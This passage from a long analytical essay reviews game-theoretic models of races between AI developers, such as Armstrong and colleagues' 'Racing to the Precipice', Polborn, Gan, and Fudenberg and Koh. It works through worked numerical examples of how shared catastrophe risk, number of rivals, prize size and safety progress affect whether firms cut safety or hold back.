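| Stag hunt (the suicide region) | 12.5 to 37.5 | 12.5 to 262.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 37.5 to 62.5 | 262.5 to 512.5 |
| Both gain on average if both try to deploy | Above 62.5 | Above 512.5 |

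Tan treats the growth of the suicide region as bad news because it adds situations in which developers might deploy at a loss. But in most of those situations, they would otherwise have been certain to deploy. If AGI is worth 50, a loss of 100 leaves the developers in a prisoner's dilemma, while a loss of 1,000 puts them in a stag hunt, where they have a chance of avoiding the race.

As in the earlier two-firm example, a larger loss also reduces how much developers need to trust each other. If AGI is worth 20 and the loss is 100, a developer should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 18 percent likely to wait. With a loss of 1,000, that threshold falls to 1.5 percent.

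Tan's premise that the winner would gain a decisive advantage doesn't rule this out, since Katzke and Futerman start from a similar premise and arrive at their trust dilemma.

Tan argues that the model fits events, because the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. But those events would also fit a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt in which neither side trusts the other, or a race between people who think the warnings are exaggerated, so we can't tell from the speedup which explanation is correct.

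### Whether waiting can last

A developer that waits today has to decide again tomorrow, when AGI may be worth more, but the table above treats deployment as a single decision. In the classic analysis of this problem, by Fudenberg and Tirole, firms choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper with time.

*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) describes a model with three phases. At first the technology costs so much that a firm would rather adopt second than first. Later it would rather adopt first. Eventually the technology is so cheap that the second firm adopts as soon as the first does, so being first no longer brings any advantage.

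The outcome depends on how the middle phase compares with the last. In one case, leading at the best moment in the middle phase is worth more to a firm than adopting together later. Both firms want to lead at that moment, so each has a reason to adopt slightly before the other. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains how this reasoning continues backwards to the date at which leading and following are worth the same. One firm adopts then, far too early, and the race has eliminated the advantage of being first. Tan's preemption threshold is the equivalent point for AGI.

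In the other case, each firm earns at least as much by adopting alongside its rival at a late date as it would have earned by leading at any earlier time. The firms can then agree on a late date, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. Preemption is still an equilibrium, so the firms face something like a stag hunt over when to adopt.

A first-mover advantage therefore does not prove that a race must happen. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2015) gives a general test for two identical players. It compares the payoff from leading now with the most the players could expect from stopping at the best time if they received the worse of the leader's and follower's payoffs. If leading now yields more, preemption is unavoidable. In Tan's winner-takes-all race, the follower never gets more than zero, so the best the two developers can do together is never to deploy. Mutual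 waiting then passes the test as long as leading would bring a loss, which is exactly the suicide region.

But the developers must also expect to stay in that region. Suppose *D* is 100 and both know that the value of AGI will rise by 5 a year, from 20 to 40.

- At 40, a developer that deploys alone expects to gain 2. Both therefore try to deploy, and each expects −9, the average of 2 for the leader and −20 for the follower.
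- At 35, a year earlier, deploying alone brings −2. That is better than waiting for −9, so both try to deploy then, and each expects −11.
- The same comparison favours deploying at 30 and at 25.
- At 20, deploying alone brings −14, while waiting a year brings −15.

Both developers therefore try to deploy at 20, although they would do much better if neither ever deployed. If the value had stopped rising at 35, they could have waited forever. With steps shorter than a year, the same reasoning leads them to try to deploy at a lower value, which falls to 12.5, Tan's preemption threshold, as the steps become very short. Steg proves a similar result for Fudenberg and Tirole's model, where the outcome approaches early adoption as the firms' opportunities to act get closer together.

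This partly restores Tan's conclusion. A developer that foresees a time when deployment will be worthwhile and the winner will take everything has a reason to move before then. The size of the disaster still matters because it sets how high the value of AGI must rise before the process starts. The threshold is 37.5 for a loss of 100 and 262.5 for a loss of 1,000. Once both developers are sure the value will reach it, the size of the disaster has no further effect on how early they deploy.

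However, the example holds the risk constant, whereas Tan assumes that the probability of an unsafe AGI falls exponentially with research time. If a certain amount of time has brought it down to 20 percent, the same amount again brings it down to 4 percent. The thresholds omit this benefit of waiting because they compare leading and following at the same moment. Tan leaves the question of when it is best to deploy to future research.

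*D* no longer cancels if we compare leading now with following later. Suppose AGI is worth 20, *D* is 1,000, and a short wait raises the probability of safe deployment from 0.80 to 0.81. The expected payoff is −194 from deploying now and −190 from waiting and then coming second. A developer would therefore do better to wait, even if it were certain to lose the race afterwards, provided that its rival waited too. If *D* is only 100, the payoffs are −14 and −19, so the developer would do better to deploy now. If reaching 0.80 took four years of research, reaching 0.81 would take about seven more weeks.

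The size of the lead a developer needs therefore matters. If it can beat its rival by deploying one day sooner, it gives up only a day's worth of safety, and the backward reasoning starts again. If deploying first means cutting several months of testing, the prospect of a large shared loss may deter it. Tan's result is most convincing for the final days of a close race between developers that can each deploy at will, and much less convincing for the years before that. Fudenberg and Koh model those years, with firms that can keep adjusting their capabilities, and find that restraint is possible.

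Progress on safety can also cause problems. With *D* at 1,000, raising the probability of safe deployment from 0.80 to 0.96 lowers the survival threshold from 262.5 to about 52. Safer AGI is therefore AGI that someone will want to deploy sooner, and in a winner-takes-all race both developers will want to be first when that time comes. Fudenberg and Tirole's firms avoid this because adopting late leaves neither firm behind. AGI developers would need a similar assurance, such as a credible promise that the loser will share in the prize.

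The evidence from ordinary industries is thin, as Hoppe found few empirical studies that tested these models directly. One, by the economist David Genesove, looked at American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses in the 1960s. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy one, which suggests that rivalry had sped up adoption. But Hoppe also cites work on 50 product markets in which almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. Being first is often worth less than people expect, though none of these markets offered a prize like the one Tan has in mind.

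### Unequal losses

Tan assumes that a disaster would cost both developers the same. Letting the costs differ doesn't by itself make the preemption threshold depend on *D*, because each developer compares its own loss as a leader with its own loss as a follower. If one would lose 100 and the other 1,000, whether they lead or follow, both still prefer to lead once AGI is worth more than 12.5.

Mutual waiting lasts only as long as the developer with less to lose is willing to wait. That developer has a survival threshold of 37.5, and the other has one of 262.5. If AGI is worth 50, the first developer gains by deploying even when its rival waits. The second would lose 170 by leading, but it knows that the first will deploy and that it would lose 200 by following, so it tries to lead as well.

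Differences in ability can help a shared disaster deter developers. In the model in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015), one firm may gain less from investing than the other, and the firms rush to be first in periods when both would rather lead than follow. If a developer's rival is still too weak to want the lead, the developer has nobody to preempt. It can then give the disaster full weight when choosing between deploying and waiting, at least until the rival catches up.

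The loss also stops cancelling if it depends on who deployed. Suppose the leader loses 100 from an unsafe AGI but the follower loses only 60, perhaps because the damage is worst near its source. The preemption threshold then rises from 12.5 to 22.5. If both losses are ten times larger, it rises to 112.5. A leader that can shelter itself from the damage has a threshold below 12.5. Tan's proposal to make the deploying developer financially liable works by adding a loss that the follower doesn't bear.

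Ordinary technologies are an extreme case of this, because the first adopter usually suffers all the harm from a failure. In Hoppe's model, the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to everyone whether it works. The firms race if success is likely, but if it is unlikely enough, each prefers to let the other try first. A small fall in the chance of success can therefore turn the race into a waiting game that leaves both firms better off. For AGI, that kind of caution would require a follower that could watch the leader fail without being harmed itself.

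## How rivals, resources and the size of the prize set the risk

In the games above, a developer either races or paces, and either deploys or waits. Real developers can also give up a little safety, for instance by cutting a few weeks of testing. Some models let developers choose how much safety to give up, so in these models a shared loss can slow a race without stopping it.

### Cutting safety to win

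The oldest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

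A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins with an AI that works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level *s*, since the AI has to work for anyone to gain. But the cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance at

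*s* = μ / (*en*).

If this is above 1, the teams take every precaution.

We can read enmity as the gain from beating a rival divided by the loss from a disaster, so a worse disaster means a lower *e*. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 75 percent when *e* is 1, 50 percent when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.25. A shared loss four times the gain from beating a rival is therefore enough to make both teams fully careful, without any penalty or agreement.

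More teams and more information usually raise the risk. The table uses the model's formulas with *e* at 1 and μ at 2, so differences in capability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
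| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each is less worried that its own AI will be the one that fails. Information raises the risk because teams can see when cutting safety is to their advantage. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, and it takes few when that lead is small.

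Both findings have exceptions. When enmity and μ are low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. And when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

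Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to complete ignorance in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That description fits companies that sell competing models to the same customers much less well.

Some experimental evidence suggests that weaker competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to continue with unsafe development after both had chosen it. Unsafe choices stayed frequent even in the treatment with the highest private risk, which went up to 0.9. But an experiment can't put anyone's life at stake, so people might be more careful in a real race.

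### The least careful developer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the winner, whereas in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) it depends on the least careful developer, whether or not that developer wins. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and stronger technology improves a developer's chance of winning.

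A player that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore does better by loosening its restrictions to match that rival's. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, however much they differ in their fear of catastrophe.

This also makes total recklessness an equilibrium, no matter how large the shared loss. Safer equilibria may exist alongside it, as in a stag hunt. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in such games would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that they would do so if they moved one after another.

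Whether a safer level can last depends only on the player who values winning most, because that player has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further. Let *v* be the value this player puts on winning, as a fraction of its loss from a catastrophe. Polborn's example is the fear in the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any such risk, so his *v* was 0. He later said he would go ahead if the probability was below about three in a million.

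Let *k* be the decisiveness of a lead, meaning how strongly the chance of winning depends on having the stronger technology. At 0 the contest is a lottery, and at very high values the strongest player almost always wins. With *n* players, a level of restriction below total recklessness can be an equilibrium only if

*k* × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *v*/(1 + *v*/*n*) ≤ survival elasticity.

The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions become 1 percent looser. The left side measures what a player gains by loosening them slightly, and the right side measures the added danger.

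Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss and the survival elasticity is 0.05. With two players, *k* must stay below about 2.1 to keep them from cutting safety. At that value, a player whose technology is 10 percent stronger than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time, so even a modest advantage can make cutting safety worthwhile. With ten players, *k* can be as high as 5.6.

Polborn proves that risk in this model is highest with two players, provided they value the prize no more than they fear the catastrophe. A lone developer has nobody to beat and takes no risk. With two players, loosening safety slightly gives the biggest boost to a player's chance of winning. With ten, the same change is less likely to be enough to beat all nine others, but a player still loses nearly as much in a catastrophe, however many others die with it.

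However, the condition covers only small steps, and when there are many players, a large step can benefit a player even if a small one doesn't. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to looseness, *v* is 0.1 and *k* is 3. Polborn's formula then gives a 2.6 percent risk of catastrophe for ten players in their safest equilibrium. But a player that loosened its restrictions by 90 percent would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 43 percent and the risk only to 4.9 percent. It would gain, so the formula's result isn't an equilibrium. The table allows for steps of any size.

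| Decisiveness of a lead (*k*) | Lowest equilibrium risk with two players | Lowest equilibrium risk with ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 30 | 42 percent | 34 percent |

Two players are still worse than ten, but by less than the formula implies. The same correction lowers the limit on *k* from 5.6 to about 3.9 for ten players and doesn't change it for two.

A larger shared loss reduces the risk in the safest equilibrium. With two players and *k* at 30, making the loss ten times as large relative to the prize lowers the risk from 42 to 7 percent. But for any given loss, if a lead is decisive enough, total recklessness is the only equilibrium. Since the most eager player decides, fear of catastrophe doesn't restrain any developer if even one of them lacks it.

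### Speed and safety from the same budget

In Polborn's model, tightening restrictions has no drawback for players except its effect on their chance of winning. Real safety work also uses researchers and computing power that could go into faster development. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

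When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause catastrophe. If the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, whereas in smaller markets they expect to gain from achieving it.

UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita is dean, published an account of the paper in which Dziuda explains why. A firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Tan's developers deploy at an expected loss for the same reason. In the model Dziuda describes, though, the number of competitors helps determine whether firms end up in that position.

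Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Extra resources can lower the risk in a market with few firms, because some of the resources go into safety, but they raise it in a crowded market. A plausible explanation is that a firm has more reason to protect an AGI it expects to profit from. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms.

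The model could also explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. Such a firm would prefer a slower and safer race, but would risk falling behind if it slowed down alone. Rules that bind all firms reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, so asking for them can be in a firm's own interest. Existing firms would also benefit from rules that keep new competitors out, so a call for regulation is only weak evidence that a firm wants everyone to slow down.

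### Is it safer to have more rivals?

Polborn is an author of both papers, yet one finds that risk is highest with two rivals and the other finds that it rises as rivals are added. The findings probably differ mainly because developers control different shares of the danger in the two models. In Polborn's own model, a developer that goes slightly further than the rest raises the risk for everyone by the full amount, whether or not it wins. This gives it a strong reason for caution, which hardly weakens as rivals join. In a race where only the winner's AI matters, a developer's carelessness does harm only if it wins, so its reason for caution weakens as rivals join. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level that each chooses.

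*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effects of rivals, resources and prize size on risk. Its model covers a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI company, or lab, chooses how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Labs that reach the end of the takeoff earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them own.

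Gan calculates how much another month of delay must improve safety before a lab will accept it. Three labs acting together would accept the delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over time, by 0.0025. When they compete, each requires a reduction of 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize. The total is 0.050 with two labs and 0.106 with four. The risk of catastrophe is then 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

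These results assume that each lab causes a smaller share of the total hazard as more labs join. If each lab's hazard is fixed instead, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then falls, so labs may race less hard as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, because each new lab adds its own hazard.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. Gan takes the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs put half their computing power into research. That choice mostly explains the contest's large role. When Gan assumes a 25 percent risk instead, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the extra danger from racing (averaged over two ways of calculating it), down from 65 percent in the main case.

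Polborn's result that extra rivals can lower the risk also depends on how much those rivals value winning. In the example with *v* at 0.1 and *k* at 3, a third developer who values winning as much as the first two lowers the risk from 6.7 to 6.1 percent, but one who values it twice as much raises the risk to 11 percent. A larger group of developers is more likely to include one who is unusually eager to win, so even this model gives little reason to welcome a crowded race.

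### What makes a race speed up

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams gradually reducing their precautions in response to each other until they reach an equilibrium. After that, a race keeps accelerating only if something else changes.

Growing resources are enough to speed up research, even if no lab changes its strategy. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles its pace. Labs that devote a constant share of their computing power to research therefore still double their pace every year.

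AI that helps with AI research adds to this. Gan assumes that a given amount of computing power achieves ten times as much at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Computing power also grows, so progress is about 28 times faster by the end of an 18-month takeoff. The first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the gain, which leaves little time to react to warnings.

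A faster takeoff can also make labs less willing to slow down. Each month of delay gives safety research more time but also adds a month of exposure to a dangerous system. In a short takeoff, the danger is concentrated in fewer months, so each month of exposure adds more risk. In Gan's model, with the strength of the contest held constant, labs put 33 percent of their computing power into research if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, 50 percent if it lasts 18, and 95 percent, the model's maximum, if it lasts 12.

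A larger prize has a similar effect. When the prize rises from a quarter to half of the industry's value at the end of the takeoff, the labs' research share rises from 8 to 50 percent and the risk from 49 to 75 percent. There are several reasons to expect the prize for being first to grow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that users' data improves a model and attracts more users, and that customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. A lab with better AI also develops the next version faster and may pull further ahead. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that sustains itself in this way until rivals can no longer catch up.

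Choi and colleagues model two firms that can either deploy at once or test first. Both firms are more likely to deploy too early when the first-mover advantage is stronger or their technologies are more similar. If the technologies are alike, a firm whose product turns out to be safe will probably face a safe competing product, so it gains more from reaching customers first. When the danger is greater, each firm may wait for the other to deploy first, as in Hoppe's model. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, so their model fits ordinary failures better than extinction.

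A self-reinforcing lead can intensify a race or ease it. Before anyone has such a lead, the prospect of gaining one raises the value of winning. Once one developer is clearly ahead, the others may drop out, as in the early patent-race models, and the leader can take more safety precautions. The pressure is probably greatest when developers are level and each expects somebody to pull away soon.

Developers may also speed up in response to each other, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. In Gan's model, two evenly matched labs always do this. A lab whose rival speeds up is less likely to win the prize, so it has less to lose from a catastrophe and becomes more willing to take risks. Three labs respond this way only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it, and four labs only if it is worth more than eight times that amount. If the prize is below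 the threshold, a lab slows down slightly when a rival speeds up.

Growing wealth, by contrast, weakens the incentive to race. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student's draft paper, combines Armstrong and colleagues' race model with the growth model that Jones uses. The longer the leader runs its AI, the richer everyone becomes, including the loser. Extra consumption then matters less to the follower and survival matters more, until overtaking the leader is no longer worth the added risk. The race ends by itself, but it can end very late. In Currie's example, the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner, and the leader's head start is worth 1.8 years of AI use. The leader then runs its AI for 139 years instead of the 40 that Jones's planner would choose, and the chance of survival is 25 percent instead of 67 percent. With a head start of at least 3.6 years,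 the leader could stop after 40 years and still win.

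## When self-interest alone can slow a race

Developers in most of the models above can't respond to each other once a race is under way. The labs in Gan's model, for example, choose a fixed share of computing power to spend on research for the whole takeoff. Real companies watch each other's releases and adjust. In two papers from 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model firms that can do this and find that they can hold back without a treaty, a fine or a regulator.

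In both papers, a disaster costs the firms all their future profits and nothing else. The danger is common knowledge between them, so they lack a deterrent only in the sense of a penalty, one of the three meanings set out earlier.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions. It rises at a constant speed *g* between zero and one.

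There is a risk of disaster only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard rate, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time given that it hasn't happened yet, is then positive and may grow with the distance above the threshold. The risk comes from existing capabilities, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's progress. Development costs nothing, so the danger is the firms' only reason to slow down.

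In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the firms' discount rate is 3. If we take the model's unit of time to be ten years, racing raises a firm's profit by 20 percent a year, and a rival's racing lowers it by 10 percent a year. So profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race, compared with 5 percent if both pace. The firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year.

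### How much danger it takes

The result depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth exactly what it is actually worth to the firms. If the danger jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, the effective hazard is that level. If the danger builds up with distance, the effective hazard is a weighted average over the race. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

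lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower cutoff | Below 0.5 (5 percent a year) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 (5 to 10 percent a year) | Both racing and pacing |
| Above the upper cutoff | Above 1.0 (10 percent a year) | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

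The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up if both slow down together. In the example, each firm loses 10 percentage points of growth from its own slower progress and gets 5 back because its rival is slower too. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 points a year, which is worthwhile only if racing brings a hazard of more than 5 percent a year.

The upper cutoff equals the loss to a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing, which is the same 10 points with nothing in return. It can still gain from slowing down if it is ahead, because the leader alone sets the risk until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above 10 percent a year, a leader on the threshold would rather have a short safe period than keep its lead.

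Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, because the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, the effective hazard is 0.9, and one firm sits exactly on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, equivalent to one year of racing in our units. If it paces, its rival catches up in two years. If both firms then race, pacing earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately, so a leader that expects this races. If the rival instead paces after catching up, the paper's formula gives the leader about 0.370, which makes pacing the better choice.

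In the earlier two-firm example, firms that stood to lose only the prize always raced. Each firm chose its speed only once, so it could race while its rival paced and keep the whole benefit. Here the rival sees the change of speed and can match it immediately, so the first firm gets little more than the payoff from a race between equals.

The threat of a future race can sustain pacing in the same way. Suppose both firms use the conditional strategy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pacing until one of them races and then racing forever. In the example, two equally capable firms at the threshold each get 0.4 from pacing and 0.3448 from racing, so neither wants to trigger the race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works for a wide range of profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, which keeps the threat to race believable. Permanent pacing is then an equilibrium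 exactly when each firm gets at least as much from pacing together as from racing together, at every level of capability they will reach. A single future stage at which either firm gets more from racing together rules out permanent pacing, and a huge jump in profits could create such a stage.

When the hazard is high, firms can have reason to hold back even without a threat. A firm that is level with its rival can pause, which leaves the rival in the lead and in control of the risk to both firms. The rival then has reason to be careful because it wants to survive. Fudenberg and Koh apply this argument repeatedly to derive an upper bound, valid in every equilibrium, on the probability of disaster by any given date. The bound requires safety to advance at more than half of top speed and the discount rate to exceed α. Tan gets the opposite result by assuming that waiting doesn't change the risk.

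However, a danger too small to restrain the firms can still be enormous. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, the firms in the example race forever, with a 33 percent chance of disaster in the first ten years. The cutoffs are growth rates, so they are higher in a fast-growing industry. If racing doubled both firms' profits each year compared with pacing, they would accept up to a 50 percent chance of disaster every year, because doubling the profit makes up for halving the chance of surviving to collect it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted any of the harm to society.

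The firms must also start close enough to the threshold. If safety is only a little behind, two evenly matched firms pause until it catches up, but if it is too far behind, they lose too much by waiting and race forever. With a fixed hazard of 9 percent a year above the threshold, the model's equations imply that they will wait at most about 15 months. At 20 percent a year, which is well into the pacing region, they will wait at most about two years and nine months. So if safety research is already several years behind, it is in these firms' interest to race even when the danger is high.

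Pacing is also not always the best arrangement for the firms. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but the frontier passes the safety threshold and the risk of disaster returns.

### Faster safety work, greater danger and patience

A higher hazard favours pacing because it makes racing worth less. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms can then advance quickly without danger and racing adds less to their profits. If safety in the example moved at 0.9 of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 10 percent a year to 1 and 2 percent. With the hazard above the threshold fixed at 4 percent a year, this change would move firms from a case where they could only race to one where pacing is an equilibrium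 and racing everywhere is not.

In the winner-takes-all race discussed earlier, progress on safety could speed up deployment. Fudenberg and Koh instead model a race with no final prize, in which firms' profits keep growing with capability and a small lead brings only a small advantage.

Firms that expect each other to race may keep racing even if safety research almost keeps up with them. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. As *g* approaches top speed, the extra profit from racing shrinks, but so does the hazard, because racing firms pull away from safety more slowly. When *g* is half of top speed, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. This limit falls to just under 4.8 when *g* is 0.9 of top speed, and it approaches 4, not zero, as *g* approaches top speed.

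The result would be different if danger jumped immediately once the threshold was passed. Both cutoffs fall to zero as *g* approaches one, so a fixed hazard of any size would eventually rule out the racing equilibrium. Whether better safety research can end a race by itself therefore depends partly on how suddenly the danger begins, which nobody knows for advanced AI.

Patience matters only when the hazard grows over time. A patient firm gives more weight to the later years, when the frontier is far above the threshold and the hazard is highest. With safety close to top speed, cutting the discount rate in the example from 3 to 2 lowers the limit from 4 to 2. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, the discount rate has no effect on the cutoffs. A company under pressure to show quick returns is therefore less likely to hold back, but mainly if the worst dangers are far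 off.

### When stopping is permanent

In the second paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each develop at full speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops can never restart, whereas a firm that paces can always speed up again. The hazard depends on how far the frontier has advanced and disappears once both firms have stopped. This is equivalent to a disaster that happens when the technology crosses some point, if the firms don't know where that point is but know how likely it is to be at each level of the technology.

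If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit on how far they will go. A firm whose rival has just stopped at the same level of technology can raise its profit by continuing, but doing so puts all its future profits at risk. At first the gain outweighs the risk, but if the hazard rises enough, the firm eventually prefers to stop too. From that point on, either firm can safely stop first, because its rival will see it and follow at once. The firms therefore never go past that point in any equilibrium.

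Fudenberg and Koh describe the limit as the point where a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profits from continuing, so if even this firm wants to stop, all firms do.

One of their examples is a contest for market share. A firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3 as its technology advances, and its share depends on its lead. With the share's sensitivity set to 1, a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 percent. When the firms are level, continuing alone raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the larger prize and 0.5 from the larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The limit is the point at which it reaches 0.8:

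limit = (1/0.4) × ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 3.5

Doubling the starting hazard to 0.4 cuts the limit to about 1.7. If the hazard started at 0.8 or more, both firms would stop immediately.

The paper also gives a minimum, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The frontier reaches at least this point in every equilibrium. The table compares both limits with the point where the firms would do best to stop together. That point is where the hazard reaches 0.3, because gains in market share cancel out when both firms advance. The probabilities in brackets come from adding up the hazard along the way.

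| Where the frontier stops (chance of disaster by then) | Starting hazard 0.2 | Starting hazard 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint stopping point for the firms | 1.0 (22 percent) | 0 (0 percent) |
| Minimum in any equilibrium | 1.9 (44 percent) | 0.9 (37 percent) |
| Maximum in any equilibrium | 3.5 (78 percent) | 1.7 (63 percent) |

With these numbers, self-interest does stop the race, but very late. Both firms would like to stop together at 1.0. If only one stopped there, however, the other would carry on, because it could still raise its profit at a rate of 0.8 against a hazard of only 0.3. Neither wants to be left behind, so both continue past the point where they would prefer to stop together. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for a starting hazard of 0.2, both firms continue to 3.5.

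The maximum rises as market share depends more on having the better technology. When this dependence is strong enough, the firms may stop at different times. One accepts second place, and the other goes further but still stops before the maximum.

The limit also depends on the hazard continuing to rise. If the hazard stayed constant at any level below 0.8, there would be no limit.

If firms could restart, threats to resume could keep a race going beyond the maximum. The same threats could also help the firms stop earlier, near the point that suits them both, much as the threat of a race sustains pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A pause that firms can reverse may therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent halt.

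### More firms, newcomers and unknown dangers

Both papers model two firms, while several companies compete at the frontier of AI. The reasoning behind the limit in *Racing to Ruin* works for any number of firms, since each can stop knowing that the rest will see it and stop too. But the limit may change with the number of firms. If we extend the same market-share rule to five firms, each has more share to gain from its rivals, so the limit rises from 3.5 to about 4.3, and the chance of disaster by that point rises from 78 to 89 percent.

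More firms could have the opposite effect on pacing. If every additional rival reduced a firm's profit as much as the first, each firm would gain less when all of them race. With three firms and the numbers used above, racing together would bring no growth, and the lower cutoff would fall to zero. Pacing would then be an equilibrium at any positive hazard, although racing could be one too. If additional rivals only split the same total damage, the cutoffs wouldn't change.

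Neither model allows newcomers. A newcomer that shares the established firms' interest in avoiding disaster would not necessarily upset pacing, since a firm that is behind already races to catch up while the leader waits. But the risk of losing the market to newcomers makes future profits less certain. This works like a higher discount rate, so it favours racing when the danger builds up gradually. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. In these models, those profits are also the firms' only reason to be careful. If stopping is permanent, a newcomer could also start a new race that the stopped firms couldn't join.

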